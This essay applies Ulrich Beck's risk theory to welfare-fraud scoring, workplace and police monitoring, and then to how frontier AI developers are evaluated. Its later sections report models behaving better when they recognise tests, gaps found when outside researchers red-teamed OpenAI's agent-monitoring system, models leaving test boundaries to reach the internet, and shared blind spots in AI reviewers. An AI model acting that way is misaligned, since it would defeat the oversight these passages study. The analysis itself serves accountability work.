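An auditor can confirm that a tool scores men and women alike without examining how the scoring affects them. Beck turned to surveillance late in his life, after Edward Snowden, who had worked as a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists secret documents in June 2013. The documents showed that the NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans and, through a programme called Prism, obtaining data from companies such as Google and Facebook. Beck then added what he called the digital freedom risk to his list of global dangers.

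Beck was thinking of intelligence agencies and internet companies that collect everyone's communications, and only part of his argument applies to software that scores benefit claimants or employees.

### A catastrophe that nobody would notice

In *The Digital Freedom Risk*, Beck argued that surveillance would not reveal its danger through a visible disaster, as nuclear power did at Chernobyl. The catastrophe would be complete control over information worldwide, and people living under it would have no way of finding out. He therefore saw Snowden as alerting people to surveillance in the way an accident alerts them to other risks. In an interview with EUROPP, a London School of Economics blog, Beck also found hope in Snowden's disclosures, because they showed that a system able to watch everyone was vulnerable to one person brave enough to describe it.

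Beck doubted that people would act on the warning for long. "The violation of our freedom does not hurt," he wrote, since nobody falls ill or loses a house because of it. He compared relying on the state to protect its citizens to asking a fox to mind the chickens, because the state uses surveillance to provide the security it has promised them. Europe's courts, parliaments and data protection officers are there to defend people's rights, but Beck thought they "fail, even if they work", because data cross the borders that limit their powers. He wanted governments to recognize data protection as a global human right. He considered encryption a poor substitute because it leaves each person to solve a global problem alone.

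The claim about pain is true of people whose records an agency copies and never reads. It is false of many people whom a program picks out. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, quotes a person who described being investigated for benefit fraud in Denmark, where the authorities use algorithms to look for suspects, as like sitting at the end of a gun. "We are always afraid," the claimant told Amnesty International. At work, a US survey by Equitable Growth (2024), a research group, found that people under heavier productivity monitoring reported more anxiety and more injuries. (Warehouses may be both dangerous and closely monitored, so the survey cannot show how much of this the monitoring caused.)

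But some harms go unfelt. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) describes a simulated workplace in the video game Minecraft, where participants had ten minutes at a time to make an iron pickaxe and a manager then rated them and set their wage. It reports that people managed by an AI accepted lower pay and worked as willingly as before. This is close to what Beck feared, although he was writing about freedom rather than wages.

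Beck's claim about institutions needs a similar qualification. A Dutch court stopped the SyRI fraud-detection system. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the judges found that the law behind it failed to balance catching fraud fairly against respecting privacy. But the system, the law and the court were all Dutch, and Beck's argument is much stronger when a foreign agency does the monitoring.

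### From a file to a suspect

Four years before Snowden's disclosures, Beck wrote that within the horizon of risk people are not good or evil but "only more or less risky". Degrees of risk replace the old distinction between legal and illegal, and nobody is entirely free of risk. He added that once people see a group as a risk, they stop seeing its other features. He was describing risk in general, but the remark fits scoring software well. Such software gives every claimant a risk score, including those who have done nothing wrong, whereas a court has to decide whether a claimant cheated.

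Officials base risk scores on records about people. In one large European city, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found that a welfare-fraud program used people's mental health history, their relationships and the languages they spoke. Programmers train a model on past investigations to identify which entries tended to go with a finding of wrongdoing, then use it to score new cases. Investigators can examine only a limited number of cases, so somebody chooses a cut-off score. An applicant just below it hears nothing, while one just above it may have to hand over bank statements or let an official into her home. The investigators' findings go into the files used to train the next model.

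This last step can preserve an old prejudice. Suppose two districts each have 50,000 claimants, 1% of whom cheat. Investigators check 3,000 people at random in the first district and 1,000 in the second, and find 30 cheats in the first and 10 in the second. A map of detected fraud shows three times as much in the first district. If managers use the map to plan next year's checks, they will again carry out three-quarters of the checks in the first district and get the same map.

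An analyst can catch this mistake by dividing the number of cheats found by the number of checks, which gives 1% in each district. But if investigators also search harder in the first district, visiting homes there and only sending letters in the second, the rate per check will be higher there too. To find out whether cheating is more common in one district, the agency would have to investigate randomly chosen people in both, using the same methods. That takes staff away from promising cases and bothers honest people, so managers have reasons to avoid it.

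### Nine hundred cheats and 4,950 honest people

Even a model trained on perfect records would raise many false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit, 1% of them cheat, and a tool catches 90% of the cheats but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

1,000 cheats × 0.90 = 900 rightly flagged

99,000 honest claimants × 0.05 = 4,950 wrongly flagged

900 / (900 + 4,950) ≈ 15%

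The tool flags 5,850 people, and about 85% of them are honest. It wrongly flags only one honest claimant in twenty, but honest claimants outnumber cheats 99 to 1.

A vendor could truthfully advertise that the tool classifies 95% of claimants correctly, even though a tool that never flagged anyone would classify 99% correctly.

Still, a 15% hit rate is far better than the 1% officials would get by choosing people at random, which would mean investigating 90,000 claimants to find 900 cheats. The tool is therefore useful for deciding whose payslips to check, but a flag alone is a very poor reason to stop someone's money. If a flag leads to a ten-minute look at the file, the false alarms take up 825 hours of staff time and the claimants may never notice. If it stops payments for a month, as suspicion could in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, nearly 5,000 honest households may be unable to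 pay the rent.

Officials can reduce the false alarms by raising the cut-off. If the tool then wrongly flagged 1% of honest claimants and caught 60% of the cheats, 600 (38%) of the 1,590 people it flagged would be guilty. But 400 cheats would get through instead of 100. When officials choose a cut-off, they make a political decision about how many honest people they are willing to investigate for each cheat.

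The figures are much worse for terrorism. Beck told EUROPP that the NSA had told Congress it found searching for a needle in a haystack ineffective and had decided to take the whole haystack. Suppose that 100 terrorists live among 100 million people, and that a very accurate tool catches 99 of them and wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand. It will flag about 100,000 innocent people, roughly a thousand for each terrorist it catches. Extending the search to another 100 million people may catch very few more terrorists, but it will produce about 100,000 more false alarms.

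### Amsterdam tries to do it properly

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a program to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers had been making that choice, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*, reports that the city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors, save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection.

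The city took unusual care with the program. The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect. The program used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. A score above 0.56 sent the application to an investigator, who first had to agree that it needed a closer look. A second investigator would carry out the inquiry, and another official would decide on the benefit. The city's data protection officer, an outside privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

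The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, did not. The city dropped some of the data it had planned to use, including age, in response to the council's objections, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. If 3% of applicants were cheating, 36% of the people flagged by the imaginary tool above would be guilty.

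The city also had to decide what counted as fair. Lighthouse Reports obtained test results for the first version of the model, which show how much that choice matters.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
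| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but against Dutch applicants by the last, because flags against Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

If two groups differ in the share of people who need investigating, no adjustment can make a model that raises any false alarms treat them equally by all four measures. If the imaginary tool makes errors at identical rates in two groups, one with 1% cheats and the other with 3%, then 15% of the people it flags in the first group will be cheats, compared with 36% in the second. Lighthouse Reports concludes that a gain on one measure always brings a loss on another. That is slightly too strong, because a poor model may have room to improve on several.

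In 2022 the team ran the model on recent applications, and investigators rechecked those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as people of Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then tested its own caseworkers for bias, which organizations rarely do, and found that they made more mistakes about women and Dutch nationals.

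To correct the model, the team reweighted its training data. It gave less weight to past cases in which non-Western applicants had made serious errors and more weight to their other cases. It did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost vanished, but the gap between parents and people without children grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that even if the model treated migrants as a whole fairly, it might still treat migrant women, for example, unfairly. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), a study using simulated data, found that the technique can shift errors onto smaller groups in which the thing being predicted is more common. Reweighting can also correct an injustice if the old records undercounted a group's cases. A city cannot tell from the records alone which of these situations it is in.

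During a pilot of about three months in 2023, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had but was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed, so the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men and made more mistakes about Dutch nationals than about others.

The model probably flagged too many people because its cut-off of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The reversal is harder to explain, and some of it may have been due to chance. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, for example, chance could explain the gap between wrongly flagging 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, but would be unlikely to explain a gap between 20% and 24.4%.

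Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. He and others wanted about a year of further tests. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council he had stopped the pilot. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The checking worked in that the tests found a fault and somebody with the power to stop the program had to explain himself to elected councillors. But it had gaps. The councillors had heard about Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to begin, after years of work on it. The city also went back to relying on caseworkers, whom its own tests had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that going back to them was a decision too. Amsterdam promised a report on bias in the human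 process but has postponed it several times. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the program as out of use. It still includes fairer treatment and better detection among the program's advantages, two years after the pilot found neither.

### When a machine marks the work

Amsterdam checked whether its program worked, but many employers seem to buy monitoring software without doing so. Scientific American reports that the worldwide market was expected to pass $4 billion in 2026, although a review of the research published the year before had found little sign that electronic monitoring improves performance. *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, a randomized trial in an online labour market, likewise found that digital surveillance had no significant effect on performance.

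Monitoring may still change how people work. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 208 people in the United States wrote captions for 20 photographs. Everyone received $8, plus $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for being interesting, effortful and accurate. The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups, telling one that a graduate student would judge their captions and the other that ChatGPT would. Neither group knew about the other.

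People who expected ChatGPT to judge them wrote longer captions, averaging 251 characters instead of 229, but spent less time on each, 85 seconds instead of 94. Their captions were 12% to 21% of a standard deviation worse than others of the same length, whether humans or an AI graded them. They were also nearly twice as likely to use outside help such as a chatbot, judging mainly by how often they pasted text. Outside help did not explain the lower quality, because captions written with it tended to be better.

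Random assignment makes it likely that the announced judge caused these differences. The finding about quality compares captions of equal length, but the judge also affected length, so it does not establish that an employer would get worse captions overall. The participants also worked for only about 75 minutes, with no job or reputation to lose. Even so, the results resemble what Power called colonization, with people producing more of what they expect the measure to reward.

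Employers may accept some loss of quality because the savings are so large. Almog and colleagues spent $11.67 and a day of programming to grade every caption by AI. Three graduate students took an average of 54 hours each to do the same job, at a total cost of $6,480.

### Watching the officials

The case for algorithmic monitoring is strongest when the people being monitored have power over others. American police officers record millions of hours of video on body cameras, and supervisors watch almost none of it. The company Truleo sells software that transcribes the recordings and rates how professionally officers behave.

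*Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports two randomized trials of AI review of police body-camera footage. In Aurora, Colorado, where the police department was already under a court-supervised reform agreement, officers behaved unprofessionally less often. Profanity, insults and threats fell by 57% among 220 officers over six months, according to The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*. In the other trial, at an agency without outside oversight, highly professional encounters became more frequent. Aurora had let its $250,000 contract for the reviews lapse by the time the results came out.

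Officers can learn what the software rewards, as the caption writers may have tried to. WBHM's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* reports that an explanation of more than 25 words earned points for professionalism, and that some officers told researchers they were tailoring their behavior to the formula. A driver may not care why an officer gives her a polite explanation, but the formula doesn't measure whether he had a good reason to stop her. A trial in two Arizona departments, *AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers*, also counted uses of force, which an officer cannot reduce by talking longer. Force fell significantly in one department, but the combined results were less certain once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested. The improvement in professionalism ratings was not statistically significant.

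In 2013 a federal court ruled that New York police had been stopping and searching people unconstitutionally, and appointed a monitor. The court later approved a study, *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?* (Voigt, Camp and colleagues, 2026), which used software to analyse what officers said on camera. When officers searched people who had supposedly consented, they used the word "search" in only about 46% of encounters and "consent" in about 13%. Officers also used more commands and profanity with Black and Hispanic people. The researchers found that their models could help human reviewers identify stops that officers had never reported.

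These models also raise false alarms, but a false alarm only means that a reviewer spends a few minutes watching a video. A person who was stopped illegally gains evidence she could hardly have collected herself, and the findings go to a court that can order changes. By contrast, a welfare agency usually both benefits from its tool and controls the evidence of the tool's mistakes.

### Whether risk cuts across class

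Beck wrote in *Risk Society* that "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic", referring to the boomerang effect, in which hazards eventually harm the people who produce them. He expected the newer hazards to create conflicts that cut across class. Mythen (2005) replies in *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?* that wealthy people can usually pay to avoid these hazards, and that the harm rarely reaches those who caused it. When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, many of the city's poorest residents had no transport out of the city.

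Mythen also thought Beck neglected how governments use talk of risk to tighten control. Writing eight years before Snowden's disclosures, he cited a British proposal to store records of phone calls, internet use and emails for at least a year. He also warned that people's fear of terrorism was extending to groups they already distrusted, such as asylum seekers and benefit claimants.

In 2013, the sociologist Dean Curran accepted that modern societies produce more risks, but concluded that this makes class matter more, because wealth buys protection from them. If tap water is contaminated, for example, families who can afford bottled water can drink more safely than those who cannot, an advantage they would not have if the tap water were clean. Beck answered that class was "too soft a category" for the inequalities he had in mind.

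By then Beck had moved some way from his sentence about smog. In his 2009 essay he described climate change as both hierarchical and democratic, and wrote that the main question about inequality was who has the power to divert dangers onto others. He distinguished the people who decide to take a risk from those who live with its side effects and had no say. He told EUROPP that digital surveillance creates new inequalities that class categories miss. He thus conceded much of what his critics wanted by making inequality central, but he located it in the power to decide rather than in income.

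Both sides can find support in how organizations monitor people. The Equitable Growth survey found that surveillance at work affected more than two-thirds of American workers, at all levels of earnings and education, which is roughly what the younger Beck would have predicted. But the consequences depend heavily on a person's position. A lawyer who dislikes having her hours logged can probably find another job, whereas a welfare office scores only people who need welfare, and they cannot apply elsewhere.

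The choice of target is also unequal. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Such a program could use similar records and would also make mistakes, but most of its false alarms would only mean that somebody received an unnecessary letter.

People also differ in their power to refuse. When journalists revealed that police in Seattle were trying out Truleo, the officers' union protested that nobody had consulted it and argued that the use of such software belonged in contract negotiations. The department cancelled its Truleo contract in early 2023. That year Amsterdam tried Smart Check on real applicants, although the committee that represented them had asked the city a year earlier to stop.

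## How the developers of advanced AI are assessed

The companies that build the most capable AI models have even more say over their assessment than Seattle's police union had, because they mostly choose who examines them and on what terms. As of December 2026, a developer tests its own model and compares the results with a safety framework it wrote. It may agree to outside evaluation, and it must report some of its findings to public bodies, mainly in Brussels and California.

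Applying Beck's ideas to these companies is again an extension, but a small one, because the companies also hold most of the evidence about the dangers they may be producing.

### Tests that the developer owns

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, assesses its models with fixed sets of test tasks, monitoring during training and use, and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains what each method can reveal and where it falls short. A model may recognize a fixed test and behave better than it otherwise would. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them, but an AI model may learn similar behaviour without anyone intending it.

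Outsiders assessing a model depend on what its developer writes down. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on three 2025 models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Each report contained useful details that the others lacked. All three were weak on examples of the test material and on the conditions under which testers had tried to draw out the model's abilities.

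Those conditions can decide the result. Suppose that a model completes a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably conclude that it can't do the task, but if each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

A low score may mean that the model is safe or that the test was weak, and readers cannot tell which unless they know how many attempts the testers made.

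The developer's safety framework sets out which capabilities it considers dangerous and which safeguards they require. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards but still released the model.

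Developers do sometimes halt training. OpenAI paused some of its training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and held back certain larger training runs for longer. But developers can also change the limits they set for themselves. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dropped a promise to pause training whenever its safeguards fell behind.

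### Evaluators by invitation

Outside testing predates the present arrangements. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said that the American and British government institutes and three private groups had tested its o3 model before release. OpenAI says it invites outside testers partly to guard against "self-confirmation".

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, accepted OpenAI's invitation to review its methods for assessing a model whose weights anyone could download. OpenAI set conditions and read METR's account before publication. METR did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a small passage comparing a published paper with an earlier draft, which OpenAI considered confidential. METR had used the comparison to discuss how OpenAI had followed up a recommendation to state its danger thresholds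 clearly.

In the autumn of 2026 the companies began to let evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic promised this in September and announced a month later, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had started work with access similar to an employee's. METR's six evaluators may publish their conclusions, and Anthropic has no veto, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). There are decent reasons for redaction, since a report on a model's knowledge of biological weapons could help somebody who wants one, but readers cannot check the reason for a particular redaction.

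Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee level" access in September. In November OpenAI let in four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. MPR News reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the terms looked much more restrictive than Altman's promise. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the group has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its makers intend.

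Apollo Research negotiated the right to publicly describe the conditions and limitations of its work at OpenAI, where its team of six will spend four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). An evaluator with this right can tell readers that it was not allowed to see something, even if it cannot tell them what it would have found. The same right would have been useful to METR in 2025.

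Anthropic has also engaged the consultancy Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture while arguing that pooled or government money would be better. The experiment with Gujarat's factories suggests that Anthropic is right about the funding. Accenture also has a business group, set up in December 2025, that helps clients use Claude, so the arrangement partly resembles Arthur Andersen's consulting for Enron. METR avoids that problem by relying on donations, but it now works inside both companies,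 so any weakness in its methods may affect both assessments.

Tests can also create risks. OpenAI disclosed that its models had gone beyond the testers' intended boundaries and reached the public internet during cybersecurity tests run by two outside partners.

### What METR found at OpenAI

The best evidence that invited scrutiny can work comes from a pilot at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. OpenAI uses AI agents for much of its own work, and a monitoring system looks for signs that they are acting against the company's intentions. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system for three weeks. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the researchers could read the company's code, its internal documents and the monitor's instructions, and that they interviewed about a dozen staff. They worked under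 escort on OpenAI's devices, which "never left the premises" (Constantin, 2026, *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*).

METR found several gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring system. Only an estimated 75% to 94% of agent activity from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). When the review began, the system also did not cover training runs that used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. This omission was serious because a model may learn bad behavior during training.

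OpenAI told the researchers that it had since fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it uses. In late October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a system that now covers every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. METR has not checked the fixes, and its review did not cover changes that were already in progress in July.

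The review did well on Bovens's criteria of information and questioning. The researchers could also pass judgement, and they published a critical verdict, although only OpenAI received the full 61-page report. Consequences depended on OpenAI's willingness to act. It apparently did act, and quickly, unlike Australia's Department of Social Services after it received its lawyers' advice. But nobody outside OpenAI could have forced it to act, or to invite anyone back to check whether the repairs worked.

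### What Brussels and California require

The law mostly selects developers by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate multiplies the model's adjustable numbers (its parameters) by the pieces of text it learns from, and then by six. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion pieces of text, so the sum is

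6 × 4.05×10¹¹ × 1.56×10¹³ ≈ 3.8×10²⁵

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶. The same Llama model is well above the EU's threshold but well below California's.

In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of models that pose systemic risks to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties are separate from the Act's conformity assessments for high-risk uses. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. A developer that signs it must write a safety framework and examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. The developer decides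 in advance what level of risk it will accept. By the time it releases a model, it normally gives the European Commission's AI Office a report justifying the release. It must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it cannot find a qualified evaluator. It need publish only a summary, and only if doing so helps to assess or reduce the risk.

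Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, test models itself, and require developers to restrict or withdraw them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

SB 53 relies more on publication. A developer above the threshold with yearly revenue of more than $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, it must publish a report that summarizes its assessment of catastrophic risks and any role outside evaluators played, though the law does not require it to use them. It must also regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, which the public may never see. Developers have 15 days to report a critical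 safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report dangers and lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it gives no official the power to stop a release.

Federal policy has been friendlier to the companies. In September 2026, six of them signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to Robles (2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). But the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

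| | Who owns the tests? | Who may publish? | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's tests and framework | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Invited evaluators | The evaluators bring methods, but the developer controls access | The evaluators, with possible redactions | The developer |
| EU rules | Mainly the developer, though the Commission may run its own | The developer, usually in summary | The developer, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
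| SB 53 | The developer | The developer must, but may redact | The developer |

### Beck's objections to limits

Beck complained that whoever sets an acceptable level also permits everything below it. This is true of a compute threshold, which measures how much computation went into training a model and is at best an indirect measure of its danger. A small model that learns from a large one's answers can acquire some of its abilities at a fraction of the cost. Neither threshold is final, because the Commission may designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk, and California officials have to review their state's definitions every year from 2027. An advantage of using compute is that a developer knows it before training starts, whereas a model's capabilities can't be tested until the model exists.

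The EU code permits risk in a subtler way. In Beck's West Germany, the government set the limits, however generous, that a chemical company had to meet. A developer that signs the code proposes its own acceptable level of risk and explains to the AI Office why it is acceptable. This may be sensible while nobody knows how to set a common level, but it makes it very important that the office be willing to disagree.

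Beck complained about the silence on poisons that the official list left out. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that gives bad medical advice to a million people, harming a few at a time, might never meet that definition. Under the EU code, developers are expected to look for other risks to health, rights and society, but they are likely to give most of their attention to the four named dangers because they have to examine those.

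Then there is the sum, which Beck illustrated with his gang of poisoners. Suppose that five developers each accept a 1% chance per year that their models will cause a catastrophe, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9% in a year, and 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5% over ten

Each company could truthfully report that it stayed within its limit. (The 1% figure is invented.) Neither the code nor SB 53 sets a combined limit for the industry, and a company that assessed only its own model would have no reason to do this sum.

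### When models grade models

AI agents produce far more work than people can read, so developers use other models to check it. OpenAI's system starts with probes that look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. A second model then reviews what the agent did, further agents investigate suspicious cases, and people respond to those that remain.

Adding reviewers helps much less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose that agents commit 1,000 violations and that each of two AI reviewers misses 100 of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss about 10. Now suppose that 60 violations are of a kind that neither reviewer recognizes, and that each misses another 40 at random from the remaining 940. Both will miss

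60 + (40 × 40 / 940) ≈ 62

Adding a third reviewer of the same kind would reduce this only to about 60, and even a hundred such reviewers would leave it at about 60. The pair with the shared blind spot disagrees about only 77 violations, compared with 180 for the other pair, so a manager who took agreement as a sign of quality would choose the worse pair.

Language models often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models in 2025 and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Using a competitor's model as the reviewer is probably still better than using one's own, but both may make the same mistakes. Human reviewers also miss errors, though perhaps not the same ones, so it makes sense to have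 people check a random sample of the cases that every model passed.

The problem also affects what the public learns about AI progress. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which could have made the figure too high by overrating the contributions of models like themselves, or too low by missing useful work. A constant bias could not easily explain such steep growth, since a rater that doubled every figure would have doubled February's too, but outsiders cannot tell whether any bias was constant.

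Anthropic had a fair reason to publish a figure of this kind. The company's *When AI builds itself* argued that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that direct evidence has to come from inside the companies. Such evidence is therefore worth having even from a flawed instrument. Evaluators who already work on site could improve the instrument by rating a few hundred randomly chosen tasks themselves and comparing their ratings with the model's.

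### Whose dangers count

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three ways of talking about AI risk, using one text for each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that AI more intelligent than people could wipe out humanity, and wants governments to halt or strictly control its development. The investor Marc Andreessen describes technology as the solution to every material problem and regulation as the threat. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) focuses on the harm existing systems do to marginalized people, and wants those people to help decide which systems get built.

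Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that such stories can narrow the choices a government considers by making one future seem inevitable. Three texts are weak evidence for this, and two of them don't fit the claim well. MIRI asks for an "off switch", which would be pointless if the future were fixed, and DAIR insists that people can refuse a technology. The comparison is more useful for showing what each group would want an assessor to look for. MIRI would want to know whether a model might escape control, and DAIR whom it already harms and whether those people had agreed to it.

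The rules for developers give more weight to MIRI's kind of question than to DAIR's. SB 53 covers catastrophes, and loss of control is one of the four dangers in the EU code. DAIR's kind of question appears in the EU's rules for hiring and welfare systems, which do not apply until December 2027. One could defend this division of labour, since a test for biological weapons and a test for biased hiring need different experts. But it means that people whom a model harms in ordinary ways have almost no part in assessing the companies that built it. Andreessen's view was influential in Washington in the autumn. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms of the White House accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

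### Six weeks or three days

In an essay on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for a slowdown in September, disclosed that the company had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay affects pretraining, the first main stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. It was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, while the company improved the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said no incident had prompted it.

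The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, explains that the effect is small because research continues during the delay, though the forecasting model probably underestimates it slightly. The group expected a larger effect from another of Anthropic's experiments, a 14-day wait before using each new model for research into more capable ones. Sustaining this practice would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, because the wait interrupts the cycle in which each model helps to build the next. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposed for legislation, would postpone it by about two months.

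Both descriptions of the six weeks can be right, because Amodei was describing a burden on his company while the forecasters were estimating an effect on the world. The forecast comes from a model with wide uncertainty, built by people who would like AI research to pause altogether. It also leaves out the delay's stated purpose. If Anthropic uses the time to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise. Outsiders will need evidence of that improvement, which the length of the delay does not provide. METR's team could be more informative than either the essay or the forecast if Anthropic lets it compare the safeguards before and after the delay.

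### Policing themselves, or practising for the law

A sceptic could say that the developers police themselves, since they write the frameworks, choose the evaluators and decide when to stop. They can also reinterpret a promise that becomes inconvenient, as Altman seems to have done. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's choice of partners but judged that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment. A company could also cite its embedded evaluators to resist stricter rules.

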